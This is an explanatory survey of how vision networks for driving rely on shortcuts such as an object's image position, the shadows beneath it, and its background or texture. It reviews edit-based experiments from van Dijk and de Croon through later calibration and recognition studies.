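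A newer test shows how a model's preference for one answer can be mistaken for knowledge of the road. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six open models with two to eight billion parameters on yes-or-no questions about bad weather and junctions. Without the image, the models often gave confident driving advice instead of pointing out that it was missing.

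They also split the accuracy by the correct answer, which anyone running an image-free test with yes-or-no questions should do. On the weather questions, PaliGemma and SmolVLM both scored 66.7% overall. PaliGemma was about equally accurate on both answers. SmolVLM was right on 85.8% of the questions where the answer was no but only 43.8% where it was yes, because it tended to answer no. With a different mix of yes and no answers, the same tendency would have produced a very different overall score.

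## Changing one depth cue at a time

To find out which visual cue a network uses, an experimenter edits one feature of an image and leaves the rest alone. Blanking a camera can't show this because it removes every cue at once. Depth estimation suits this test because simple geometry predicts how much each edit should change the estimated distance.

Depth cues usually agree, which makes it hard to tell which one a network uses. In an ordinary photograph, a car farther down the road is both smaller and closer to the horizon, so a network could use either cue and give the same answer. Researchers can separate the cues by making images in which they conflict, for example by shrinking a car without moving it up the frame, and checking which cue the output follows. Van Dijk and de Croon used this method on networks trained on KITTI, and their study is still the most complete example for driving.

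### Two ways to get distance from one image

Light reaches a camera in straight lines through one point, so the scene and its image form similar triangles. An object V metres tall and Z metres away is f × V / Z pixels tall in the image, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. This leads to two formulas for distance.

The first uses apparent size. If an object is H metres tall in reality and h pixels tall in the image, then h = f × H / Z, and so

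Z = f × H / h.

The second is the earlier formula for vertical position, with y now the image row of the ground contact point, where the object meets the road, and y_h the row of the horizon (rows count downwards). Y is again the camera's height. The contact point is Y metres lower than the camera, so it appears f × Y / Z pixels below the horizon. Rearranging gives

Z = f × Y / (y − y_h).

KITTI's camera is mounted 1.65 metres above the road and has a focal length of about 721 pixels. A car 1.5 metres tall and 20 metres away is therefore about 54 pixels tall in the image, and its wheels touch the road about 59 pixels below the horizon. Both numbers are half as large when the car is 40 metres away.

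The size formula works on any terrain but requires the object's real height, so the network has to recognise what the object is. The position formula works without recognising the object, but it requires flat ground, a known camera height and the correct horizon. KITTI meets the conditions for both because its cars are similar in height and its camera stayed in the same position on the vehicle. A network could therefore score well on KITTI using either formula.

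Van Dijk and de Croon expected these two cues to matter most. Other cues that people use, such as haze and blur, are weak in small images of nearby traffic, and one object blocking another shows which is closer but not how far away either is.

### Pasting cars into photographs

The tests covered four published networks. MonoDepth was trained on pairs of images taken side by side, SfMLearner and LKVOLearner on video, and Semodepth on both image pairs and lidar measurements.

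They cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI images and pasted them into others where the corresponding stretch of road was empty. For instance, a car cut from the lane to the left was pasted into another left-hand lane. They assigned each object's original size and position a relative distance of 1, then increased the distance in steps of 0.1 up to 3. At a relative distance of 2, a correctly edited car is half as tall, and the point where it touches the road is half as far below the horizon.

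They made three versions of each series:

- In the control images, size and position both changed as they would in reality.
- In the position-only images, the car moved towards the horizon but stayed the same size.
- In the size-only images, the car shrank but its contact point stayed where it was.

To measure the estimated distance, they averaged the network's output over a flat patch on the front or back of the car. Averaging over the whole car would have mixed in the car's estimated length, which probably depends on its size in the image.

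On the control images, three of the networks gave roughly the right distances and LKVOLearner overestimated them, so pasting alone did not disrupt most of the networks' estimates. When only the car's position changed, all four still estimated distance with moderate errors. When only its size changed, none of their distance estimates changed, even when the car had shrunk to a third of its original height.

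MonoDepth's estimates varied more in the position-only images than in the control images, so a car of the wrong size did have some effect. But people seem to use size much more. Van Dijk and de Croon cite an experiment in which the apparent size of cubes affected how far away people judged them to be, even though the people did not know the cubes' real size and could also see their position.

An image with conflicting depth cues often has no single correct answer. A tiny car that still touches the road at the same point could be a toy at the original distance, in which case the networks' unchanged distance estimates would be correct. The experiment shows which cue the networks used, but testing whether relying on it causes errors requires a change that makes the cue misleading.

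### Tilting the camera

Tilting the camera changes an obstacle's height in the image but leaves its distance below the horizon almost the same. When a car brakes, for example, its nose dips and the whole scene moves up in the image. A network that finds the horizon in each image can still judge correctly how far away the obstacle is, but one that assumes a fixed horizon will place it too far away.

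In unedited KITTI images, the horizon moves by up to about 10 pixels in either direction. Van Dijk and de Croon used lidar to find its true position in 1,892 images and compared this with the horizon implied by MonoDepth's output. MonoDepth outputs disparity, which is the shift of a point between two side-by-side cameras and is inversely proportional to the point's depth, Z. On a flat road, disparity therefore decreases linearly towards the horizon, where it reaches zero. To find the implied horizon, Van Dijk and de Croon fitted a line to the road's disparity in each output and extended it to zero.

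A plot of MonoDepth's estimated horizon against the true horizon had a slope of 0.60, so on average MonoDepth corrected for about 60% of a shift. A slope of 1 would have meant that it tracked the horizon fully, and a slope of 0 that it used a fixed horizon.

The second formula gives the effect on distance. With f = 721 and Y = 1.65, f × Y is about 1,190. The contact point of an obstacle 20 metres away is 59.5 pixels below the horizon. If the scene moves up by 10 pixels and the network doesn't correct for the shift, it uses 49.5 pixels instead and places the obstacle at 1,190 / 49.5 = 24 metres. If it corrects for 60% of the shift, 4 pixels of error remain.

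| True distance | Scene moves by 10 pixels | Estimate with no correction | Estimate with 60% correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Down | 17.1 m | 18.7 m |
| 20 m | Up | 24.0 m | 21.4 m |
| 50 m | Down | 35.2 m | 42.8 m |
| 50 m | Up | 86.3 m | 60.1 m |

Ten pixels correspond to a tilt of only 0.8 degrees. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance, and it is larger in the dangerous direction, where the obstacle seems farther away than it is.

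The true correction may be somewhat higher than 60%, because random errors in the lidar-based horizon would flatten the slope. The range of natural shifts was also small, so van Dijk and de Croon imitated larger tilts by cropping a 993 by 300 pixel window from each image at seven heights, up to 30 pixels above or below the centre. They compared the network's output for each crop with its output for the central one, so this test did not need lidar. In their earlier version of the study, which covered only MonoDepth, the slope for these crops was 0.71. With a 71% correction, the obstacle at 50 metres would appear at about 45 or 57 metres.

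All four networks underestimated the shift in the cropped images, and their distance estimates for obstacles changed with the height of the crop. Since cropping doesn't change how far below the horizon an obstacle is, the networks must have relied partly on its position in the frame.

A similar test rotated the windows by up to 10 degrees to imitate a camera that leans to one side. All four networks detected the lean but underestimated it. On a real car, this error would make the estimated distance depend on whether an obstacle was on the left or the right.

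### What MonoDepth needs to detect an obstacle

To use the position formula, a network must first find the object's contact point and outline. MonoDepth's failure to detect the refrigerator shows that it sometimes can't do this. Van Dijk and de Croon investigated why with further edits, which they tried only on MonoDepth.

They first changed colour and texture across whole images. The table gives the absolute relative error, which is the size of the error divided by the true distance, averaged over all measured pixels.

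| Images | Absolute relative error |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.124 |
| Greyscale | 0.130 |
| False colours, original brightness | 0.128 |
| Each class in one unrealistic flat colour | 0.192 |
| Each class in its average colour | 0.244 |

Removing or falsifying colour made little difference as long as the pattern of light and dark remained. Flat colours harmed performance much more, and realistic flat colours harmed it most. Unrealistic flat colours did less harm, probably because they contrast more strongly with one another.

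Painting each class in one colour removes shading as well as texture, and probably shadows too, since a shadow on the road belongs to the road class. The test shows that something in the brightness pattern matters to MonoDepth, but not that it needs texture. The next experiments narrowed down which part of the pattern matters.

Van Dijk and de Croon pasted triangles onto the road, some with a car's texture and some plain black. MonoDepth detected both kinds and placed them at distances that matched their lowest points, so it didn't need a familiar shape or surface. It also detected a car whose interior they had erased, and filled in the space between the edges. When they erased only the bottom edge, the output showed the two sides of the car as separate thin objects.

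They then varied the brightness and thickness of the bottom edge over 60 background images. They compared each estimated distance with MonoDepth's estimate for a complete, realistic shape in the same place. A black edge had to be at least 13 pixels thick to bring the average difference below 10%. A white edge failed even though it contrasted with the road about as strongly. A black edge also worked better than one with realistic texture. MonoDepth was therefore responding to darkness at the base of an object rather than to contrast in general.

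Adding a black shadow also made MonoDepth detect a pasted dog that it had missed without one. When the refrigerator had a shadow, MonoDepth detected it only up to the gap between its two doors, apparently because the network treated that horizontal line as the top of the object.

### Do newer networks behave the same way?

The 2019 study did not establish whether the networks relied on position rather than size because KITTI's camera never varied or because of their architecture. All four were convolutional, and a convolutional network recognises a pattern more easily when the pattern has moved than when its size has changed.

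A 2023 replication ran many of the tests on DPT-Hybrid, a depth network that combines convolutional layers with a transformer, which can directly relate parts of an image that are far apart. DPT still used the contact point, but relied on it less and gained accuracy from an object's size. It followed changes in camera pitch better than MonoDepth, and it detected the refrigerator without an added shadow. However, DPT had trained on a much larger and more varied set of images, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data.

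In *GenDepth*, Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2023) took several networks trained only on KITTI and tested them on DDAD, a driving dataset from the United States and Japan. Three convolutional networks had absolute relative errors of 0.37 to 0.38, compared with 0.218 for MonoViT, which adds transformer layers. Architecture therefore seems to affect how well a network performs on a new dataset, even when the training images are the same.

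Varied data helped more in their simulator experiments. A convolutional network trained in CARLA with one fixed camera had an error of 0.301 on images from cameras with many heights, tilts and focal lengths. The same network had an error of 0.071 after training on images from such cameras, even though its input didn't identify the camera. A convolutional network can therefore learn to infer the camera's properties from the scene, but training with a single camera doesn't require it to.

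In *Exploring Geometric Consistency for Monocular 3D Object Detection*, Lian, Ye and colleagues (2021) tested M3D-RPN and CenterNet, two detectors that place 3D boxes around cars from a single image. As in the 2019 study, they pasted cars into KITTI images and varied size and position separately. These detectors behaved differently again, with predicted distances that responded to both cues, but especially to size.

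The difference may come from the detectors' training labels, which are boxes that give each car's real dimensions and so make the size formula easy to learn. The depth networks never received such labels. Whatever the reason, the preference for vertical position is not a general property of vision networks trained on KITTI.

The detectors used size but were still unreliable. Lian and colleagues also made edits in which size and position changed together, as they would in reality, so that a detector using either formula could still be right. They scored the detectors by average precision for nearby, unobstructed cars, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half.

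| Edit | M3D-RPN | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 | 49.9 |
| Image enlarged or reduced | 31.3 | 23.3 |
| Image cropped, then padded to its original size | 40.2 | 38.8 |
| Camera moved forwards or backwards | 25.6 | 25.9 |
| Cars pasted at new distances | 35.2 | 36.2 |

To find the weak component, Lian and colleagues took the correct boxes and replaced one property at a time with the detector's estimate. M3D-RPN's main problem with the pasted cars was estimating distance. Using its estimated distances reduced the score to 43.3, while using its estimated dimensions reduced it to 83.4 and using its estimated positions in the image reduced it to 97.3.

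Some of these losses may come from the editing itself. To imitate a moving camera, Lian and colleagues used another network to estimate the depth of every pixel, then shifted the pixels and filled the gaps with neighbouring ones, which can make the image look odd. The drop for pasted cars is more convincing, although the detectors also misjudged those cars' dimensions more often, which suggests that pasting had some side effects.

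Lian and colleagues trained CenterNet on KITTI and tested it on nuScenes. Training with edited images of this kind raised its score from 10.2 to 19.4. This supports the idea that the detectors performed poorly with another camera partly because they used the cues inconsistently.

### Information a model has but may not use

Depth foundation models are trained on very large and varied image collections so that they work on almost any photograph. They might have learned a better mix of cues than the networks from 2019, but most recent research has tested what information they contain rather than which cues determine their output.

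In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) examined 20 large vision models, including the depth foundation model Depth Anything V2. They kept each model fixed and trained small probes on its internal features to perform six tasks, each related to a cue that people use to judge depth. The task for vertical position was to locate the horizon, and the task for size was to identify which of two objects was larger in reality. The other four tasks involved shadows, occlusion, perspective and the density of surface texture.

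Depth Anything V2 had the best average score. Models that did better on these tasks generally also estimated depth better. But MiDaS, an older depth network, did worse than several models that had never trained on depth, so training a model to estimate distance doesn't guarantee that its features represent the cues well.

A model may carry this information without using it to estimate depth. Danier and colleagues tried to test its use more directly by training DINOv2, a general vision model, on the six tasks. On an indoor depth test, accuracy was 87.8% with the original features, 87.1% with the new ones and 88.5% with both combined. Cue information may therefore help, but such a small gain is weak evidence about what the model normally relies on.

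Editing images gives slightly more direct evidence of which cues a model uses. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) altered images to suppress or preserve particular cues and measured how the depth-related features of DINO, a modern vision model, responded. Most of these features fell into three groups, which responded to perspective lines, to shadows and soft changes in light, or to boundaries between smooth and detailed regions. Shadows therefore affect some of DINO's depth-related features, but this doesn't show that DINO would miss an object without a shadow.

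Vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images, provide the clearest recent example of unused information. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked eleven of these models which of two objects was closer. They used computer-generated scenes, so they could make the farther object look larger or sit lower in the frame without changing the true distances.

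Qwen3-VL-8B was right 94.4% of the time when both cues agreed with the true order, 50.2% when size was misleading, and 42.8% when vertical position was misleading. Guessing would give 50%. Misleading position lowered accuracy more than misleading size in eight of the eleven models. Yet a probe on Qwen's internal features identified the closer object in 99.0% of the scenes with misleading position. When Zou and Marttinen strengthened this internal signal, without giving the model the correct answer, accuracy on those scenes rose from 42.8% to 71.4%.

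Their photographs show why the models might favour position. When two objects were at clearly different heights in the frame, the lower one was closer in 76.3% of pairs, but when they differed clearly in size, the larger one was closer in only 58.1%. *CueClash* (2026) also sets position in the picture against position on the ground, and compares the resulting bias in vision-language models with that of the 2019 depth networks.

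Zou and Marttinen's photographs did not come from driving, and their task was to answer a question rather than produce a depth map. None of these experiments shows whether Depth Anything V2 estimates depth from an object's size or its position in the image when the two conflict. Pasting cars into KITTI images, as van Dijk and de Croon did, would show this directly, without access to the model's internal features.

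### Supplying the camera's calibration

Koledić and colleagues accept that depth networks rely heavily on vertical position, but argue that this reliance is worth keeping. A ground vehicle's camera sits at a known height, and most obstacles stand on the road, so the position formula is geometrically sound. A network that relied only on size would do poorly on unfamiliar objects and on surfaces that contain no objects. Typical sizes also differ between countries, which caused problems for the lidar detectors trained on small German cars. Koledić and colleagues think the problem is that the network has to estimate the camera's properties, which engineers already know.

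To see which camera properties mattered, the researchers trained a network in CARLA with one fixed camera, then changed one property at a time. Lowering the camera from 1.5 to 1.2 metres, tilting it, or changing its vertical focal length made the estimated distances of the road and the objects on it much less accurate, but changing its horizontal focal length did not. The errors mostly matched the position formula, which predicts that a network calibrated to a camera height of 1.5 metres will overestimate distances by 25% when the camera is at 1.2 metres. Some errors did not fit, so the network was probably using other cues as well.

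Their remedy, GenDepth, also takes as input the distance at which a ray through each pixel would hit a flat road. They compute this distance from the camera's height, tilt, focal length and image centre, so it changes when the camera does. They trained GenDepth on CARLA images from many simulated cameras and on real images from KITTI. The table compares its absolute relative error with that of Monodepth2, MonoDepth's successor, which was trained only on KITTI.

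| Test dataset | Camera height | Monodepth2 | GenDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDAD | 1.56 m | 0.378 | 0.121 |
| Argoverse | 1.68 m | 0.501 | 0.135 |
| Waymo | 2.12 m | 0.399 | 0.154 |
| nuScenes | 1.51 m | 0.281 | 0.175 |

The improvement is large, but the table is weaker evidence about vertical position than it may seem, because the cameras also differ in focal length. Monodepth2 did worst on Argoverse, even though Argoverse's camera is at almost the same height as KITTI's. At the image sizes used in the test, KITTI's focal length is about 370 pixels and Argoverse's is about 820. Both distance formulas include focal length, so a network that had learned KITTI's value would place objects at about 45% of their true distance whichever formula it used. The CARLA experiment is better evidence that position was responsible, because it changed only camera height.

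Providing the calibration was not enough to make a network use it. A version trained only on CARLA images, with the ground-distance input, had an error of 0.182 on DDAD. Adding real images from KITTI raised the error to 0.266. Koledić and colleagues think the network learned to recognise real photographs and predicted depth as if they all came from KITTI's camera, ignoring the calibration it received. This caused no errors in training because every real training image did come from that camera. The same kind of shortcut can arise in any pooled dataset where each source has its own camera.

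They then trained the network so that its internal features no longer distinguished simulated from real images, and only then added the calibration. The error fell to 0.125, and a further adjustment lowered it to the 0.121 in the table. This fits their explanation, since whether the network used the calibration could no longer depend on how realistic an image was.

### Position against size, with calibration for both

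GenDepth does not show whether calibrated position works better than calibrated size. *GVDepth* (Koledić, Petrović and colleagues, 2024) compared the two by training versions of one network on each of five datasets and testing them on the other four.

The plain version predicts distance directly. The size version predicts distance as if every camera had the same focal length, and a formula then corrects for the real one. The position version predicts the image row where a point would meet the road if dropped straight down, and the position formula converts that row into a distance using the camera's height, tilt and focal length. Another version makes both the size and position predictions and gives more weight to the one with the lower estimated uncertainty.

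Some of the relative errors, in per cent, were:

| Training data | Test data | Plain | Size | Position | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | DrivingStereo | 25.6 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 10.2 |
| KITTI | Waymo | 31.6 | 19.1 | 13.4 | 14.3 |
| KITTI | Argoverse | 46.3 | 10.5 | 14.7 | 10.5 |
| KITTI | DDAD | 16.1 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 11.8 |
| Waymo | KITTI | 18.3 | 18.2 | 8.3 | 10.9 |
| DDAD | KITTI | 59.4 | 12.5 | 22.2 | 12.3 |

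The position cue gave a lower error than the size cue in 13 of the 20 combinations of training and test data, and using both was best in 14. Koledić and colleagues conclude that position generalises better. But position had the lower error in all eight combinations that involved Waymo, whose cameras are unusually high, and in only five of the other twelve. Its main advantage therefore seems to be that it corrects for camera height.

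The size version may also use position. Its correction accounts for focal length, but the network could still learn how image row relates to distance at the training camera's height. A network that did this on KITTI would place objects in Waymo about 22% too near, which is similar to the measured error of 19.1%. The comparison would be more reliable if the experimenters also pasted cars into the images to check that each version followed its intended cue.

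Calibration has limits too. An error in the recorded height or tilt causes an error in distance, and Koledić and colleagues suggest that this contributed to some of the position version's poor results. The formula also needs a visible contact point, and the network's estimated uncertainty rose for a car whose wheels were out of view. In such cases, size is a useful second source of information.

A calibration file also does not record how far the car is pitching at a particular moment. It would correct for a camera mounted at a different height, but not for the 10-pixel shift in the worked example. In a test on KITTI, the errors of the size and position versions rose by similar amounts as the road departed from the plane assumed in the calibration. The position version was therefore no more sensitive to this departure than the size version, but an accurate estimate while the car is braking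 still requires measuring the tilt, either from the image or with a motion sensor.

### Which of the 2019 findings are shortcuts?

Relying on vertical position meets the three criteria for a shortcut if the network has learned KITTI's camera height and tilt as constants and is intended for use on other cars. Vertical position predicts distance in KITTI, the network's distance estimates followed position when size stayed fixed, and the estimates became wrong when the simulated tilt changed. Even on the original car, the rule causes errors when the car pitches. A network that receives and uses the correct height and tilt no longer depends on the constants.

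Ignoring apparent size makes the four networks' reliance on position more dangerous. If the horizon shifts, a car's unchanged size is evidence that its distance has not changed, but the networks did not use it. Ignoring size is not a shortcut in itself, because a shortcut is a rule that works only on the benchmark, and ignoring size is the lack of a rule.

The dark shadow edge under an obstacle is the strongest candidate for a shortcut that calibration can't repair. Van Dijk and de Croon found these shadows under almost all the cars in the KITTI images they examined, though they did not count the shadows. MonoDepth's output varied with the brightness and thickness of the edge in a controlled test, and the model missed objects without one.

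The evidence of harm is weaker because it comes from a few pasted objects and a single network. A real refrigerator on a road would usually darken the ground at its base, so pasting one in without a shadow exaggerates the problem. A stronger test would use photographs of real obstacles, with distances measured by lidar, and compare obstacles of similar size and distance. Some would have a thick dark strip beneath them and others only a faint one, as happens under an overcast sky. If MonoDepth missed the obstacles with faint strips more often, that would show its reliance on shadows causes failures on real roads.

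## Changing surroundings, colour, texture and shadows in recognition tasks

Matched pairs are easier to judge in recognition than in depth estimation, because most edits should leave the correct answer unchanged. For example, the correct label is still "car" after an experimenter replaces the street behind a car with a beach. If the network's answer changes, either it was relying on the street or the editing itself disrupted recognition, and the experiment needs controls to tell which.

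### Editing with controls

Experimenters can replace an object's surroundings to test whether the network still recognises it. They can also remove the object to test whether the network still reports it or mislabels what remains. Both edits damage the image, because cutting leaves hard outlines and filled-in areas often look blurred.

One control is to make an edit of equal size elsewhere in the image, which shows how much any such edit disturbs the network. Another is to repeat the cutting and pasting without changing the feature under test, for example by moving a cow from one meadow to another. Comparing predictions image by image also helps, because accuracy can stay similar when many predictions change, if about as many become right as become wrong.

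In a hypothetical example, a tester has 1,000 photographs of pedestrians at marked crossings and suspects that a detector relies on the stripes. In one copy of each photograph, the tester paints plain asphalt over the stripes. In the control copy, the tester leaves the stripes and paints over an equally large patch of ground elsewhere.

| | Found without stripes | Missed without stripes | Total |
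|---|---|---|---|
| Found in control copy | 850 | 70 | 920 |
| Missed in control copy | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

The share of pedestrians found falls from 92% to 87%. Behind this 5-point drop are 90 changed answers, 70 for the worse and 20 for the better. If the stripes made no difference, the changes would split about evenly. McNemar's test, the usual check, divides the squared difference by the number of changes:

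(70 − 20)² / (70 + 20) = 27.8.

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance only one time in 20, so the stripes probably matter to this detector. The test assumes the photographs are independent, so ten frames of the same pedestrian should count as one photograph.

Suppose the detector found 94% of the pedestrians in the unedited photographs, 92% in the control copies and 87% in the copies with stripes. Without the control copies, the tester would have blamed the stripes for the whole 7-point drop, although the editing caused 2 of those points.

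### Animals, backgrounds and textures

The studies that established this kind of test used ordinary photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The training pictures came from ten locations in the American Southwest, and the test pictures were taken on other days at the same locations and at nine new ones. The classifier misidentified the animal in 19% of the test pictures from familiar locations and 41% of those from new ones.

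The background may not fully explain the higher error rate at new locations. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, removing most of the background, the error rates fell to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones. A crop keeps the lighting, the viewing angle and the type of camera, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Researchers still use the pictures to test how well networks perform in a new region, for example in *WildIng* (2026).

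In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) edited ImageNet pictures to isolate the effect of the background. They sorted the pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or of a random class. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of two ResNet-50 networks.

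| Training data | Original pictures | Background from same class | Background from random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 |
| Only the nine classes | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 |

Both networks lose about 20 points between the original pictures and the random backgrounds, but the middle column shows that they don't depend equally on the background. The network trained on all of ImageNet loses 14 of those points even when the new background fits the object, probably because of the cutting and pasting, and only 6 because the background is wrong. The figures are roughly reversed for the other network. Across all the networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, the wrong background accounted for a loss of 6 to 22 points.

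Another influential experiment compared how much people and neural networks rely on shape and texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose it 22% of the time.

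The experimenters then trained the same architecture on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. Its share of shape answers rose to 81%. The architecture could therefore learn to use shape, so the preference for texture came largely from the training data.

### Do newer models still depend on the background?

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. They removed the original object from each of 1,137 scenes, filled in the gap, and then pasted objects into the scenes. For each scene, they ranked the classes of object they could insert by how different they were from the removed object's class. They measured this difference by averaging the class similarities that ten trained classifiers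 had learned.

Every model became less accurate as the mismatch between object and background grew, with a drop of between about 9 and 19 points from the best-matched to the worst-matched pairs. The decline remained after Bersch and colleagues controlled for the object's size and position and for visible edges around the pasted object. These results show that models still depend on backgrounds, although the figures are not directly comparable with those of Xiao and colleagues, whose test had nine classes instead of about a thousand.

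Two details limit what this implies for driving. Accuracy declined with mismatch when Bersch and colleagues measured mismatch by visual similarity between classes, but not when they used a dictionary-like hierarchy of words. Most backgrounds lowered accuracy as the mismatch grew, but a minority raised it. Nature scenes caused most of the drop, while human environments more often raised accuracy, so results on streets could be quite different.

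One of the transformers made some errors even though many separate image patches still indicated the correct object. Using these patches to re-rank the final answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop the method. Like the vision-language models that misjudged depth, the network contained useful information that its answer did not reflect.

Newer architectures seem to have a weaker preference for texture. *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation* (Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which transformers relied more on shape when classifying images.

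### Removing cars from street scenes

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, applied object removal to segmentation. They used UperNet, trained on ADE20k, a general collection of indoor and outdoor scenes with 140 classes. They erased one object at a time, filled the hole using a second network, and checked whether the segmentation of the other classes changed by more than a set amount.

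Removing a car changed how the network segmented the road in 21% of the images containing both, and the sidewalk in 22%. In one example, the network labelled part of the road as sidewalk after the car was removed. Shetty and colleagues infer that the network used cars to tell road from sidewalk.

Most other removals had little effect on the rest of the image, and the paper presents this as evidence that the filling-in did not cause the effect seen when cars were removed. This check is reasonable, but editing an equally large area of the road itself would be a stronger one, because cars are large and the patches that replace them border the road. The measure also combines improvements and losses. Counting each separately, by comparing results with and without the car, would show how often removing it did harm.

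Unedited images provide some of the missing evidence. The table shows how well UperNet's segmentation matched the correct one, measured by intersection over union.

| | Road | Sidewalk |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a car (258) | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Images without a car (149) | 0.68 | 0.40 |

Scenes without cars may simply be harder, for example because they include more footpaths and unmarked lanes. To make the network rely less on context, Shetty and colleagues also trained a version on images with objects removed. This version scored 0.72 and 0.46 on the images without cars, while its scores on images with cars hardly changed. Reliance on cars therefore probably explains part of the gap. The rest could come from harder scenes or from reliance that the training did not remove.

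This reliance on cars comes close to meeting the three conditions for a shortcut. Cars usually stand on roads, removing the cars changes the network's output, and the network does worse on roads without cars, which are a normal part of driving.

Some dependence on surrounding objects is not a fault. Removing a plant changed the segmentation of its pot in 50% of cases, often to "trash can", which an empty pot resembles.

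A standard score can hide such reliance. Shetty and colleagues also tested classifiers that decide whether an object is anywhere in a photograph. The classifier for computer mice had an average precision of 0.88, but in more than 90% of cases it scored an image with the mouse erased higher than one that showed the mouse but lacked another object, such as the keyboard. *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection* (2024) makes the same criticism of the usual scores for object detectors.

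### Bicycles, riders and pedestrians

Removing one object at a time works when the experimenter can list the objects that might matter. *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, 2019) searches for the relevant surroundings automatically. The method replaces everything outside an object with a uniform colour, then restores the smallest part of the surroundings that returns the network's confidence to its original level. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues applied it to a segmentation network on 500 Cityscapes images and recorded the classes of the restored parts.

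When the network labelled a rider correctly, bicycles made up 22% of the restored context and buildings 11%. When it mislabelled a rider as a pedestrian, bicycles made up 10% and buildings 24%. For pedestrians mislabelled as riders, bicycles made up 18%, compared with 3% for pedestrians labelled correctly.

These figures are consistent with a network that identifies riders partly by their bicycles. This is reasonable, since a rider is by definition a person on a bicycle. The mistakes may not come from a shortcut either, because a rider whose bicycle is hidden behind a parked car looks like a pedestrian. To show that the bicycle caused a mistake, an experimenter would have to remove it from the image and see whether the label changed.

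Hoyer and colleagues tested a network on a photograph from outside Cityscapes. It labelled a cow on a road as a horse, and when they removed the surroundings, the label changed to cow. A single image is little evidence of how often this happens, but in this one the surroundings overrode the visible evidence. Editing the image is useful because a map of the pixels that influenced a prediction can mislead. *Lost in Context* (2024) shows one such map that highlights a sofa although the background influenced the answer.

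### Pasting objects where they do not belong

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. At some positions, a leading object detector missed the elephant or labelled it a chair. At others, the detector stopped detecting a cup or a book that the elephant did not touch.

To measure how common this was, they moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. They counted a position as affected if the boxes around the original objects overlapped those in the unedited image by less than 0.5 on average. About 21% of positions were affected, but only 4.5% when they excluded positions where the pasted object covered part of another detected object. Most of the effect therefore came from objects blocking one another, which is a real but separate difficulty.

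The remaining 4.5% is weak evidence of reliance on context. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that pasting creates abrupt edges unlike those in natural photographs. Unusual combinations of objects can't fully explain the errors, because copying an object to another part of the same image caused similar ones. Moving a meaningless patch of the same size across the same positions would show how much of the effect depends on what the pasted object is.

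They found clearer evidence in an image where a detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. The label stayed wrong when they blanked everything outside the detection box, but it became correct when they also blanked the pixels inside the box that were not part of the cat. A box around an object nearly always includes some background, so a detector can use the surroundings even when it processes only the box.

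### Networks that learn from one cue only

Mixing the shape of one object with the texture of another is difficult in a street scene, which contains dozens of objects. Mütze and colleagues asked how much a segmentation network can learn from each cue alone. They made special versions of the Cityscapes training images, trained a new network on each, and tested it on ordinary Cityscapes images:

- For colour, the network received one pixel at a time, so it could not learn any pattern.
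- For texture, they cut patches from each class and arranged them in random cells, which removed the objects' shapes.
- For shape with colour, they smoothed away the texture but kept the main edges.
- For shape alone, they kept only the contours.

The table gives intersection over union, averaged over the 19 classes, in per cent.

| Cues in the training images | Convolutional network | Transformer |
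|---|---|---|
| Contours only | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Texture and colour | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| Shape and colour | 42.2 | 50.5 |
| Everything except hue and saturation | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| Everything | 65.2 | 66.4 |

Using only the colour of individual pixels gave 11.3%. Removing hue and saturation lowered the score by only one or two points, which resembles the small effect of greyscale images on MonoDepth. The ranking of the cues was nearly the same for both architectures.

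The low score for contours is misleading because the network was trained on contour images but tested on segmenting photographs. When Mütze and colleagues converted the test images to contours as well, the convolutional network trained on contours reached 55.8%, while the version trained on smoothed images reached 48.5% on smoothed test images. The ranking of the cues therefore depends on the test images. Mütze and colleagues conclude that neither shape nor texture clearly dominates.

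The most useful cue also varies within an image. Texture worked best for large areas such as road and vegetation, and shape for small objects and the borders between classes. In CARLA, the network trained on texture and colour scored 56.5%, compared with 75.7% for the network trained on all cues. This gap was much larger on Cityscapes. Mütze and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulator's small set of textures, which identify the classes unusually well. A network trained in CARLA could therefore learn to recognise those particular textures, which would not help it on a real road.

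These scores, like a high value of V, show which cues a network could use, but not which it uses when all of them are available.

### Backgrounds and shadows on traffic signs

A traffic sign's surroundings can reveal its meaning. For example, motorway signs tend to have open sky behind them, while signs for low speed limits are more often in front of houses. A classifier usually receives a tight crop around the sign, which limits this cue but leaves some background at the corners. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) examine the problem for vehicle perception in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*.

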